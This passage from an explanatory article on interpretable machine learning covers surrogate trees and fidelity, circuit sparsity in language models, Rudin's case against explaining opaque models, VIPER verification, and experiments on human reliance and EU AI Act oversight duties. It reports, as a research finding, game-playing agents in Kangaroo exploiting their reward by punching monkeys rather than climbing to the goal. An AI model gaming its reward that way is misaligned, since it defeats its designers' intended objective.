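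3. It generates artificial cases that would reach this node, and the network labels them too.
4. It adds the test that best separates the network's answers. A branch where almost all the answers are the same becomes a leaf.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no branch needs another test or the tree reaches a size limit.

The third step solves a problem with ordinary tree programs, which have fewer records to work with further down the tree. Of the 1,000 patients in the earlier example, only 90 are old smokers with a negative blood test, which leaves few records for choosing another test on that branch. Trepan can generate as many such patients as it needs, because the network produces an output for any of them. Since Trepan uses only the network's outputs, it works for any other kind of model as well.

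Fidelity measures how good the imitation is:

fidelity = (test cases where the tree and the network agree) / (all test cases).

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still get all of a network's rare predictions wrong. Suppose a network predicts a rare disease for 100 of 1,000 patients. The smallest possible surrogate, a single leaf that always answers "no disease", disagrees with the network on all 100 but agrees on the other 900, so its fidelity is 90%.

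The surrogate's errors can also be concentrated in a group that nobody thinks to check. Suppose a network has learned the full disease rule, but its surrogate uses only the blood test. In the example population, the two disagree only about the 90 old smokers with a negative test, so the surrogate's fidelity is 91% overall but zero for that group. Someone who reads the surrogate will conclude that the network ignores age and smoking, although they determine its answer for all 600 patients with a negative test.

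A surrogate can even hide the network's mistakes. If the network is wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients and the surrogate tree has a fidelity of 90%, all 50 mistakes could be among the 100 patients on whom the two disagree. With only two possible answers, the tree would be right about all 50, so an inspector reading it would find none of the network's mistakes. A report on a surrogate should therefore give its fidelity separately for each answer and for each group of people that matters, and show where the disagreements are.

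### Surrogates with more familiar concepts

Confalonieri and colleagues tried to make Trepan's trees easier to understand by changing which features they use. They gave the program an ontology, a formal map of the concepts in a field from the most general to the most specific. They assumed that people understand general concepts better, and measured how specific a concept is by its information content:

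information content = 1 − log(concepts under it) / log(all concepts).

Their small example of a loan ontology has 13 concepts by their count. Two of these come under "loan applicant", including "loan applicant" itself, so its information content is 1 − log 2 / log 13 = 0.73. The program multiplies a test's usual score by one minus the information content, which is 0.27 here. A test on a specific concept therefore has to separate the cases much better than a test on a general one to score as high. The program never uses a feature that is missing from the ontology.

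Of the 63 volunteers who tested the trees, 34 saw trees about loans and 29 saw trees about heart disease. Each volunteer saw six trees, in three sizes, with and without the ontology. In the classification task, they found the tree's answer for a described person. In the inspection task, they judged statements such as the claim that a man's level of education affects his eligibility for a loan.

| Result | Ordinary Trepan | With ontology |
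|---|---|---|
| Classification, correct | 87% | 94% |
| Classification, average time | 43 s | 24 s |
| Inspection, correct | 78% | 90% |
| Inspection, average time | 36 s | 27 s |

Tree size explains little of this difference. On an index that combines the number of leaves with the number of branches, the ontology reduced the average from 3.56 to 3.46 for the heart trees and from 2.89 to 2.63 for the loan trees. Size also had an effect of its own, as volunteers made more mistakes with more complex trees. Piltaver and colleagues did not find this when people classified animals. Their trees had at most 11 leaves, while the largest trees here had between 21 and 30 tests.

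The volunteers were friends and acquaintances of the researchers, and 28 of them had doctorates. The study also used only one pair of trees for each subject and size, so the difference could come partly from the particular features in those trees. A larger set of trees would show whether the general concepts themselves help.

All the questions were about the tree, not the network. The ontology lowered fidelity slightly, from 92.73% to 92.63% for loans and from 89.23% to 88.17% for heart disease. Confalonieri and colleagues consider this a small loss, and a rough calculation supports them. If people's mistakes in reading the tree are independent of the tree's disagreements with the network, a person will predict the network's answer correctly about 80% of the time with the ordinary tree and about 86% of the time with the tree that uses the ontology.

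However, some of the fidelity figures are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. A surrogate can lose at most one point of accuracy for each point of disagreement with its network. The heart network was right 94.65% of the time, so a tree with 89.23% fidelity should be right at least 83.9% of the time on the same cases. The paper reports 82.43%, so these figures cannot all describe the same cases.

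### Training a network that a short tree can imitate

A tree fitted to a finished network usually has disappointing accuracy and fidelity, according to Schaaf and colleagues. In 2018, Mike Wu and colleagues therefore proposed changing how the network itself learns. Their method, tree regularisation, penalises a network if the tree that imitates it has long paths:

cost = error + λ × (average path length of the surrogate tree).

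The penalty λ works like the penalty per leaf in pruning. For example, one network is wrong in 8.5% of cases and its surrogate needs 1.78 tests on average, while another is wrong in 11.5% of cases and its surrogate needs one test. The error rate plus λ times the average number of tests is lower for the first network at λ = 0.01 (0.103 versus 0.125) and lower for the second at λ = 0.05 (0.165 versus 0.174).

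This penalty is hard to minimise. Training changes a network's weights in small steps, and choosing each step requires knowing how it would affect the penalty. But a separate program has to grow a tree before it can calculate the average path length, and that length can jump when a weight changes slightly. Wu and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights. Schaaf and colleagues object that training two connected networks takes a lot of time and careful tuning.

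Their alternative penalises the weights directly, favouring boundaries that a tree can represent with few tests. On a graph of age against blood pressure, an ordinary test in a tree, such as "age over 65", is a vertical or horizontal line. A neural network unit that combines both features produces a sloping line, which a tree can only approximate with a staircase of many tests. The first part of the penalty pushes most weights towards zero, so each unit depends on few features. The second part keeps the units from all relying on the same features. Schaaf and colleagues report that this penalty produced smaller trees with higher fidelity than the others they tried.

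Both methods change the network that the tree is supposed to explain. If a disease depends on the sum of two measurements, a network that avoids sloping lines may become less accurate. High fidelity then shows that the tree describes the new network well, but it doesn't show whether the tree describes the network that the hospital might otherwise have used.

### Three checks or 23.56

A count can also make a model look simple by covering only the readable part of it. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, present NEXUS, a system that plays games with a short list of rules and several neural networks. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers, shoots enemies and has to surface for oxygen. The rules choose a skill:

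1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue divers.
4. Otherwise, fight.

A neural network for the chosen skill then decides how to move and when to fire.

Emunds and colleagues count how many conditions a reader checks before reaching a decision. The four rules take 1, 3, 4 and 4 checks, an average of 3. The rival system, NUDGE, has 16 rules with 46 conditions and averages 377/16 = 23.56 checks. Both averages treat every rule as equally likely to apply, although some situations in the game are much more common than others.

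The comparison also assumes a different kind of reader for each system. The NUDGE reader checks every condition of a rule before moving on to the next rule, while the NEXUS reader stops as soon as the answer is clear, so low oxygen alone is enough for the first rule. A NUDGE reader could also stop early, because a rule fails as soon as one of its conditions does. In the best case, she would need one check for each rule that fails, and NUDGE's average would drop to about 10.4. NEXUS would still need far fewer checks, but its advantage may be closer to three times than eight.

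The larger problem is that the two sets of rules explain different things. NUDGE's rules choose the moves, such as going up or firing left. NEXUS's rules show that the submarine is trying to rescue a diver, but not which way it will turn. The networks that decide this have layers of 64 units, and two neighbouring layers of that size have 64 × 64 = 4,096 connections between them. Jo and colleagues' measure would include these connections, and the three checks would hardly affect the total.

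Emunds and colleagues state that their count covers only the rules, and that their claims concern why the system selects a skill, not how it carries the skill out. They leave a study with users to future work. A count of three checks may be a fair measure for someone who only wants to know the system's current goal, but it doesn't measure how well a person could predict the submarine's movements.

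A second version of NEXUS shows the weakness of the count more clearly. Its rules only determine which skills are allowed, and a neural network chooses among them. Fighting is always allowed, so whenever another skill is also allowed, the reader cannot work out the choice from the rules. Yet this version has the better score, at 2.5 checks per decision.

### Counting connections inside a language model

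Researchers who study the inside of neural networks also use size to measure how understandable a model is. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron (a unit inside the network) then has few connections, which should make it easier to see what the neuron does.

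They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task to a set standard. It disabled the other parts by fixing them at their average values. The researchers counted the connections in each circuit and took the geometric mean over the tasks, which keeps one very large circuit from dominating the result. For example, the geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 is 100.

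The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and a later part of the network copies that information to the place where the text has to end. When the researchers disabled circuits and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the tasks fell sharply.

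This count, like the path length of a tree, measures the part of a model that is needed for one task. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the model uses nine of them for this task. A reader who understands those nine still does not know what the other 32 do when the model processes different text.

Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". They also spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, working out what the parts do. In one task, the model has to tell whether a list is inside another list. They found that it averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. From this they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. A successful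 prediction about unfamiliar inputs is much better evidence of understanding than a low count, though here the people making the prediction were the researchers who had built the models.

Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. Making a model sparser also makes it worse at predicting text. Larger models ease this tradeoff, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

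Counting connections also assumes that a reader can interpret each one. In an ordinary network, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models. A circuit with 20 connections may therefore be much harder to read in an ordinary model than in a sparse one.

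### Language models as readers

A test with readers would avoid the problem of units, since people can try to predict the output of any kind of model. But such tests are slow and expensive, and some researchers now use language models in place of people. The language model receives an explanation of how a classifier works and predicts the classifier's output for new cases, and a better explanation should lead to better predictions.

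Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that language models can do well on this test without relying on the explanation. Their classifiers sorted texts, for example by the profession of the person described in a biography. The researchers chose the test cases so that the classifier classified half of them correctly. A language model that ignored the classifier and always gave the correct profession would therefore score 50%.

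On several datasets, language models scored above 70% when given only the class names, with no explanation or examples of the classifier's answers. A score of 70% means they matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, even if they matched every answer it got right. The same texts probably misled both the language models and the classifier.

Explanations added little to these scores. Three of the four language models improved slightly, and the fourth did not follow this pattern. In one comparison, two explanations of how the classifier recognises dentists led to the same average score on that group of professions. One mentioned teeth and dental degrees, and the other mentioned scholarships and professors as evidence against the person being a dentist. Explicitly telling the language models to imitate the classifier generally worsened their scores.

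Hiding the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", keeps general knowledge from giving the answer, but an explanation can then score well by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues tried an explanation that only revealed which profession each label stood for. It contained no information about how the classifier works, yet it scored higher than all the other explanations of its type.

These results do not prove that the language models ignored the explanations. Explanations helped more when the classes were hard to tell apart, as with anger and annoyance. The language models also answered without reasoning step by step first and were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, so larger ones might make better use of the explanations. Poché and colleagues recommend using unfamiliar or difficult tasks, several language models, and more cases where the classifier is wrong.

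The same precaution would be useful for decision trees. A researcher could swap the two answers below the smoking test in the compact disease tree and ask a language model what the tree predicts for an old smoker with a negative blood test. A model that follows the tree will answer "no disease", while one that relies on medical knowledge will probably answer "disease".

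## Do understandable models lead to better oversight and better-placed trust?

Understandable models can improve oversight, but they don't always do so. Researchers have found serious faults by reading trees and proved that some trees never make a particular mistake. But in experiments with 3,800 people, seeing how a model worked did not make people rely on it more wisely, and it often made them worse at correcting its large errors.

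The usual argument has four steps:

1. A person can read the model and see how it reaches its outputs.
2. She can therefore notice when it has a bad reason for an output.
3. She can then correct the model or refuse to follow it.
4. As a result, she trusts it where it is right and not where it is wrong.

Suppose a doctor reads the version of the disease tree in which the two answers below the smoking test are swapped. If she notices the mistake and the hospital corrects it, she has good reason to keep using the tree. But any of these steps can fail. She might follow the branches correctly without asking whether they make sense. She might notice the mistake but have no power to change the tree. Or she might be so pleased that she can read the tree that she stops checking its answers.

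Oversight needs warranted trust, which means relying on a model where it is right and not where it is wrong. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) write that a lack of transparency undermines trust, and define trustworthiness as a system's ability "to be trusted by the user". By that definition, a model is trustworthy even if people trust its wrong answers.

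### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin (2018; journal version 2019), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and others who make high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read, not opaque models with explanations attached. An explanation, in her sense, is a second model that imitates the first, as a surrogate tree does. It must be wrong somewhere, because if it always agreed with the original, nobody would need the original. If it agrees 90% of the time, a reader can't tell which 10% of the explanations to ignore.

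A model built to imitate another can match its predictions and still misrepresent how the original makes them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A second model could match most of its predictions using a rule about race. A judge who read that rule would think the original model uses race when it doesn't.

Rudin's main example is the reoffending tool COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors into account and whose formula is a trade secret. She compares it with a rule list that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

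1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Florida data, COMPAS and the rule list had similar rates of both kinds of error, but the list's predictions are much easier to challenge. Rudin reports that typing errors are common in COMPAS calculations and have sometimes affected bail decisions. If a clerk records four prior offences instead of three for a 30-year-old, the rule list's prediction changes from "no arrest" to "arrest", and the defendant can see which number to dispute. COMPAS uses a secret formula and 130 factors, so a defendant may never find out that the error mattered.

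People can also see what a readable model leaves out. The seriousness of the current charge is not an input to COMPAS, so the judge is supposed to allow for it separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. The rule list leaves out the seriousness of the charge too, but a judge can see that in a few seconds. She can also see that it predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no record, and decide whether that is acceptable.

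One of several replies to Rudin is that simple models can't match complex ones on every problem, especially with images. She accepts that some high-stakes decisions might require an opaque model, but writes that she has not come across any.

Her claim that explanations must be wrong also applies only to explanations that imitate the whole model. An abductive explanation can be exactly right about one prediction without replacing the model that made it. But finding one for a large neural network may take far too much computing time.

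Part of the problem with COMPAS is that the model is secret. Rudin notes that experts designed it without a standard machine-learning program and that, judging by its documentation, people could probably interpret the model if the company published it. Disclosure might therefore solve much of the problem without a simpler model. Rudin considers commercial incentives a major obstacle to both disclosure and simpler models, since a company would struggle to charge for each prediction from a rule short enough to fit on a postcard.

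An understandable model can be as accurate as a complex one and still perform poorly. In Nemecek and colleagues' COMPAS comparison, even XGBoost was wrong about nearly a third of the people, so a judge who fully understands the rule list may still be following a rule that is often wrong.

### Finding a fault by reading

Rudin also describes her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the accuracy of different learning programs differed by at most 1%. Because the team could interpret the results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were produced, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. This is her own account of one project, and no second team used opaque models for comparison, but it shows how the first three steps of the argument can work in practice.

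In a popular story about an undetected fault, which may never have happened, an army trained a neural network to recognise tanks in photographs. The network supposedly learned to recognise the weather instead, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny ones, though versions differ on such details. Rudin gives a better example from 2018, when Zech and colleagues noticed that their medical neural network was using the word "portable" printed on X-ray images. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word may help predict illness, but it gives a doctor no information about the patient's lungs.

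The clearest case of a readable model exposing a wrong goal comes from the video game Pong, in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball and each scores when the other misses. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes game-playing programs whose decisions people can inspect. Each program takes a list of the objects on the screen and calculates relations between them from a set that people chose, such as distances and speeds. A small neural network learns which move to make, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree. On nine Atari games, these programs scored about as well as ordinary neural networks or better.

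When the researchers read the Pong tree, they found that it chose moves mainly by comparing the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball. They then found that the opponent's paddle followed the ball's height with a small delay, and that these two heights had a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

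To test this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The scores of both the readable programs and the ordinary neural networks fell to the level of random play. Yet importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's decision, had marked the ball and both paddles. Anyone who looked at those maps would have thought the network based its moves on the ball, as it should.

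The researchers fixed this by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the program. It then played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

They found a different kind of fault in Kangaroo, a game in which a mother kangaroo has to climb to her captured joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than climbing, so the programs stayed there and punched monkeys. The programs completed the level once they were given an extra reward for getting closer to the joey. They had been doing what their reward encouraged, so fixing the fault required changing the reward and not only the inputs.

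Researchers had studied Pong for years without knowing about the fault. Hiding the opponent would have revealed it without a tree, but reading the tree suggested that test. The people who read the tree were the researchers who had built it, and we don't know how many others would have questioned a tree that compares the two paddles, particularly one that was winning.

Readable programs can learn bad shortcuts too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested game-playing programs on altered games that should be no harder for people. In one version of Freeway, a game about crossing a road, all the cars stand still. Every type of program did significantly worse overall on the altered games. The programs of Delfosse and colleagues had the smallest drop, about 20%, but this may be because they work with objects instead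 of pixels, not because people can read them. The researchers also had 128 people play 15 of the games and an altered version of each, and concluded that people adapt to such changes far better than the programs.

Some newer work replaces trees with computer code. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025), a language model writes and revises Python programs that play Atari games. The paper calls these programs "human-readable by design". *Code to Control* (2026) reports a Pong score of +18, out of a possible +21, for a similar approach. The researchers also inspected the programs to see what the language model had learned, which matters because it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether a program follows the ball or the opponent.

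Using a language model to read a tree is riskier. *ReShap* uses one to describe its Ms. Pac-Man tree in ordinary language. But *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a language model may draw on what it already knows about a game instead of describing the policy accurately. Its description of the faulty Pong tree might then include following the ball, a sensible strategy that the tree lacked.

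### Checking a tree that nobody can read

Oversight does not always require a person to understand the model, because a computer can check whether the model ever does something people want to rule out. Trees are well suited to such checks. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, the method Delfosse and colleagues later used to convert their networks into trees.

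VIPER trains a tree to imitate a neural network by the better of the two methods described earlier, but concentrates on situations where a mistake is costly. It gives each situation s the weight

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a).

V(s) is the total reward from s onwards if the network chooses every move. Q(s, a) is the total if the first move is a and the network chooses the rest, and the minimum is over all possible moves. While the ball in Pong is moving away, even the worst move does little harm, so the weight is close to zero. When the ball is about to reach the paddle, a bad move can lose the point, so the weight is high. This avoids adding tests to the tree for unimportant choices. VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score in Atari Pong, while a tree trained by imitation without the weights needed 7,967.

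Bastani and colleagues then measured how much the numbers describing a situation could change before the tree chose a different move. For each leaf with a different move, their program finds the smallest change that would lead there, then takes the smallest of those changes. The program took less than three seconds for each of five random situations. A tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of them and gave no answer within an hour for the fifth.

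Kohler and colleagues object that such comparisons use different software for trees and networks, so the times depend on the software as well as the models. When they checked neural networks of different sizes with a single tool, the time still rose exponentially with the networks' complexity.

A stronger result came from a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. A tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in tests. Bastani and colleagues wrote the rules of the game and the tree as formulas and used a program to search for a starting position from which the tree would lose. The program found one in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen, and the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it.

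The researchers examined this case by hand and found a group of situations in which the tree made a clearly bad move. Adding one test at the top of the tree fixed the problem, and so did making the paddle slightly longer. For each version, the program then proved in less than five seconds that the tree never loses. The original neural network did not make this mistake, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether it made others.

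People could understand the fault in the small tree and repair it by hand, but a model as large as the 769-node tree can be easy to check and still hard to comprehend. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* points out that people can't work through the calculations of deep VIPER trees, even though a computer can always list the conditions behind a move.

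Research on checking policies has since gone in two directions. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) applies the tree approach to groups of robots, such as drones that send each other messages. The number of combined situations grows quickly with group size. If each robot can be in 10 situations, a group of five can be in 100,000. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) also covers tools that check neural networks directly, without a tree. It argues for proofs over testing alone, since tests can miss rare failures.

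A proof covers only the property someone chose to check, and it can be only as good as the description of the world it relies on. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that their Atari Pong tree never loses, because they did not have the exact rules for how the ball moves. Proving that a small change in the inputs leaves a move unchanged would not have exposed a tree that follows the wrong paddle. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports a related problem with programs that simulate board games. A simulation can predict the results of random moves accurately enough to pass its check and still lead to bad play, for instance because it gets a rare rule wrong.

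### Seeing the model and missing its mistakes

The people who found these faults had studied a model before anyone used it. Most users instead look at one case at a time, with the model's answer in front of them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether a readable model helps in that situation. (A conference version followed in 2021.)

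Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of an apartment's features. Some participants had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Half of the participants with each model saw its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and the other half saw only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models' rounded predictions were the same for all the ordinary apartments, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

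After ten practice apartments, participants saw 12 more. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. If m is the model's prediction, g the participant's guess at that prediction and u her own estimate, then

simulation error = |m − g|, and deviation = |m − u|.

A small simulation error means she can work out what the model will do, and a small deviation means she follows it. If she guessed that the model would predict $1 million, it predicts $1.2 million, and her own estimate is $1.1 million, her simulation error is $200,000 and her deviation is $100,000.

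As the researchers expected, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model had the smallest simulation errors. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate on average than the people using it. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model were more confident in its predictions by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this did not change how closely they followed them.

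The last two apartments tested whether people would notice when the model was badly wrong. Each had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers had invented, had three. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced both much too high. People who saw the weights could have spotted the problem from that figure, but they stayed closer to the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who didn't see them. For the two-bathroom apartment, the two groups did not differ significantly in how closely they followed the model, but those who saw the weights made larger errors about the real price, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

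Three more experiments tested possible reasons for this result:

| Experiment | People | Main change | Effect of showing the weights on correcting large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Worse for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, closer to the rest of the country | Worse for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before they saw the model | No significant difference |
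| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The third experiment also measured reliance in another way. If u₁ is someone's estimate before seeing the model's prediction m, and u₂ is her estimate afterwards, then

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|.

If a participant moves her estimate from $800,000 to $1 million after the model predicts $1.2 million, the weight is 0.5, because she has moved halfway to the prediction. This measure separates people who changed their minds from those who agreed with the model all along. By this measure, there was still no significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Calling the hidden model a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

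Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed errors. One is information overload, in which people reading the weights paid less attention to the apartment. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, people who could simulate the model well had just written down a price close to its inflated one. People who could not see the weights often guessed a lower price, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, and that guess may have kept their own estimates down. In the third experiment, everyone had their own earlier estimate in front of them instead.

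The fourth experiment did not ask people to guess the model's prediction, but those who saw the weights still did worse unless a message told them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Anchoring on their own guess therefore can't be the whole explanation. Overload is consistent with the result, although this experiment used only the two-feature model, and it is a little surprising that so few numbers could overload anyone. The weights may instead have made the high price seem reasonable, since someone who sees that each bathroom adds $350,000 can explain the price of an apartment with three. A warning would help in either case, and the experiment did not record what people were focusing on, so it can't show which explanation is right.

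In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight of the model's weights had the largest simulation errors, deviated furthest from its predictions on ordinary apartments and made the least accurate estimates. The researchers noticed this only when they went back over the data, so it is weaker evidence than the results of their planned tests. It is consistent with the idea that showing people a model helps only if the model is small.

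These results may not apply to every readable model. The participants were lay people working online for a flat payment, and the model was a weighted sum, not a tree. A doctor reading a tree for a disease she treats every day might do better. Although readability didn't help the participants price apartments, it did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues find the model's weaknesses. They designed the trap apartments by looking at the weights and seeing that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms.

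They suggest having a second model flag unusual cases, asking people for their own judgement first, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them. Each would be easy to try with the disease tree. For example, a nurse could record her own opinion before seeing the tree's answer, and open the diagram only when the two differ.

### Trust and warranted trust

People can follow a model more often without getting better at telling when it is wrong. For example, a nurse who always accepts the full disease tree's answer is right for 915 of 1,000 patients. Because there are only two possible answers, she adds a mistake each time she overrules a correct answer and removes one each time she overrules a wrong answer. If she overrules 2% of the correct answers, she adds about 18 mistakes, so she has to overrule more than 21% of the 85 wrong ones to make fewer mistakes than the tree.

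To do better than the tree, the nurse has to be about 11 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a correct one, because the tree gives 915 correct answers for every 85 wrong ones. With a more accurate tree, the ratio would be higher. This helps to explain why people can do worse than an accurate model even when they see everything it does. The calculation counts all mistakes equally, but a nurse who mainly wants to avoid missing the disease could reasonably accept more false alarms.

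Researchers have to measure reliance separately for correct and incorrect answers to find out whether trust is warranted. A single rating, like the one participants gave the tree in *ReShap*, measures how much people trust a model, but not whether they trust it more when it is right. An explanation that made people accept 10% more of the correct answers and 10% more of the wrong ones would probably raise the rating, even though people would be no better at telling the two apart.

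*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), reports a similar result. In the experiment, 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. They relied more on its answers, both correct and incorrect, when these came with explanations. They relied less on incorrect answers when these came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. The explanations were supporting details in a text, not a view of how the model worked, so the experiment does not test readable models directly. It does suggest that an explanation is most useful when it gives people something to check.

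### Time and authority to overrule

A nurse who spots a bad reason in the tree can act on it only if she has time to think about the case and permission to override the tree. If her hospital gives her one minute per patient and requires a written justification whenever she disagrees, she may follow the tree even when she knows it is wrong. Similarly, a defendant who finds a mistake in a rule list needs a judge who will consider it. Delfosse and colleagues could repair their Pong program because they owned the whole system and could retrain it.

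The European Union's AI Act contains duties of this kind for "high-risk" systems, which include many that organisations use for hiring, lending, education and justice:

- Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that describe its accuracy and its limits.
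- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand what it can and can't do, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret and override its output, and stop it.
- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

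Article 26 adds that the organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these articles limits a model's number of nodes, depth or any other measure of size. A hospital could breach Article 14 with a seven-node tree if its software gave the nurse no way to override the tree's answer. A developer could in principle meet Article 13 with a much larger model if its output and instructions were clear enough.

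The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them, as the *National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which applies from August 2, 2026 under the Act's original timetable. But it covers only decisions that involve high-risk systems, so it is unclear how much people can use it before the other duties begin.

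Article 86 also requires information that a readable model doesn't contain. A loan applicant who studies the bank's entire tree can find out why it put her in the "refuse" leaf, but not whether a loan officer considered that result or simply accepted it.
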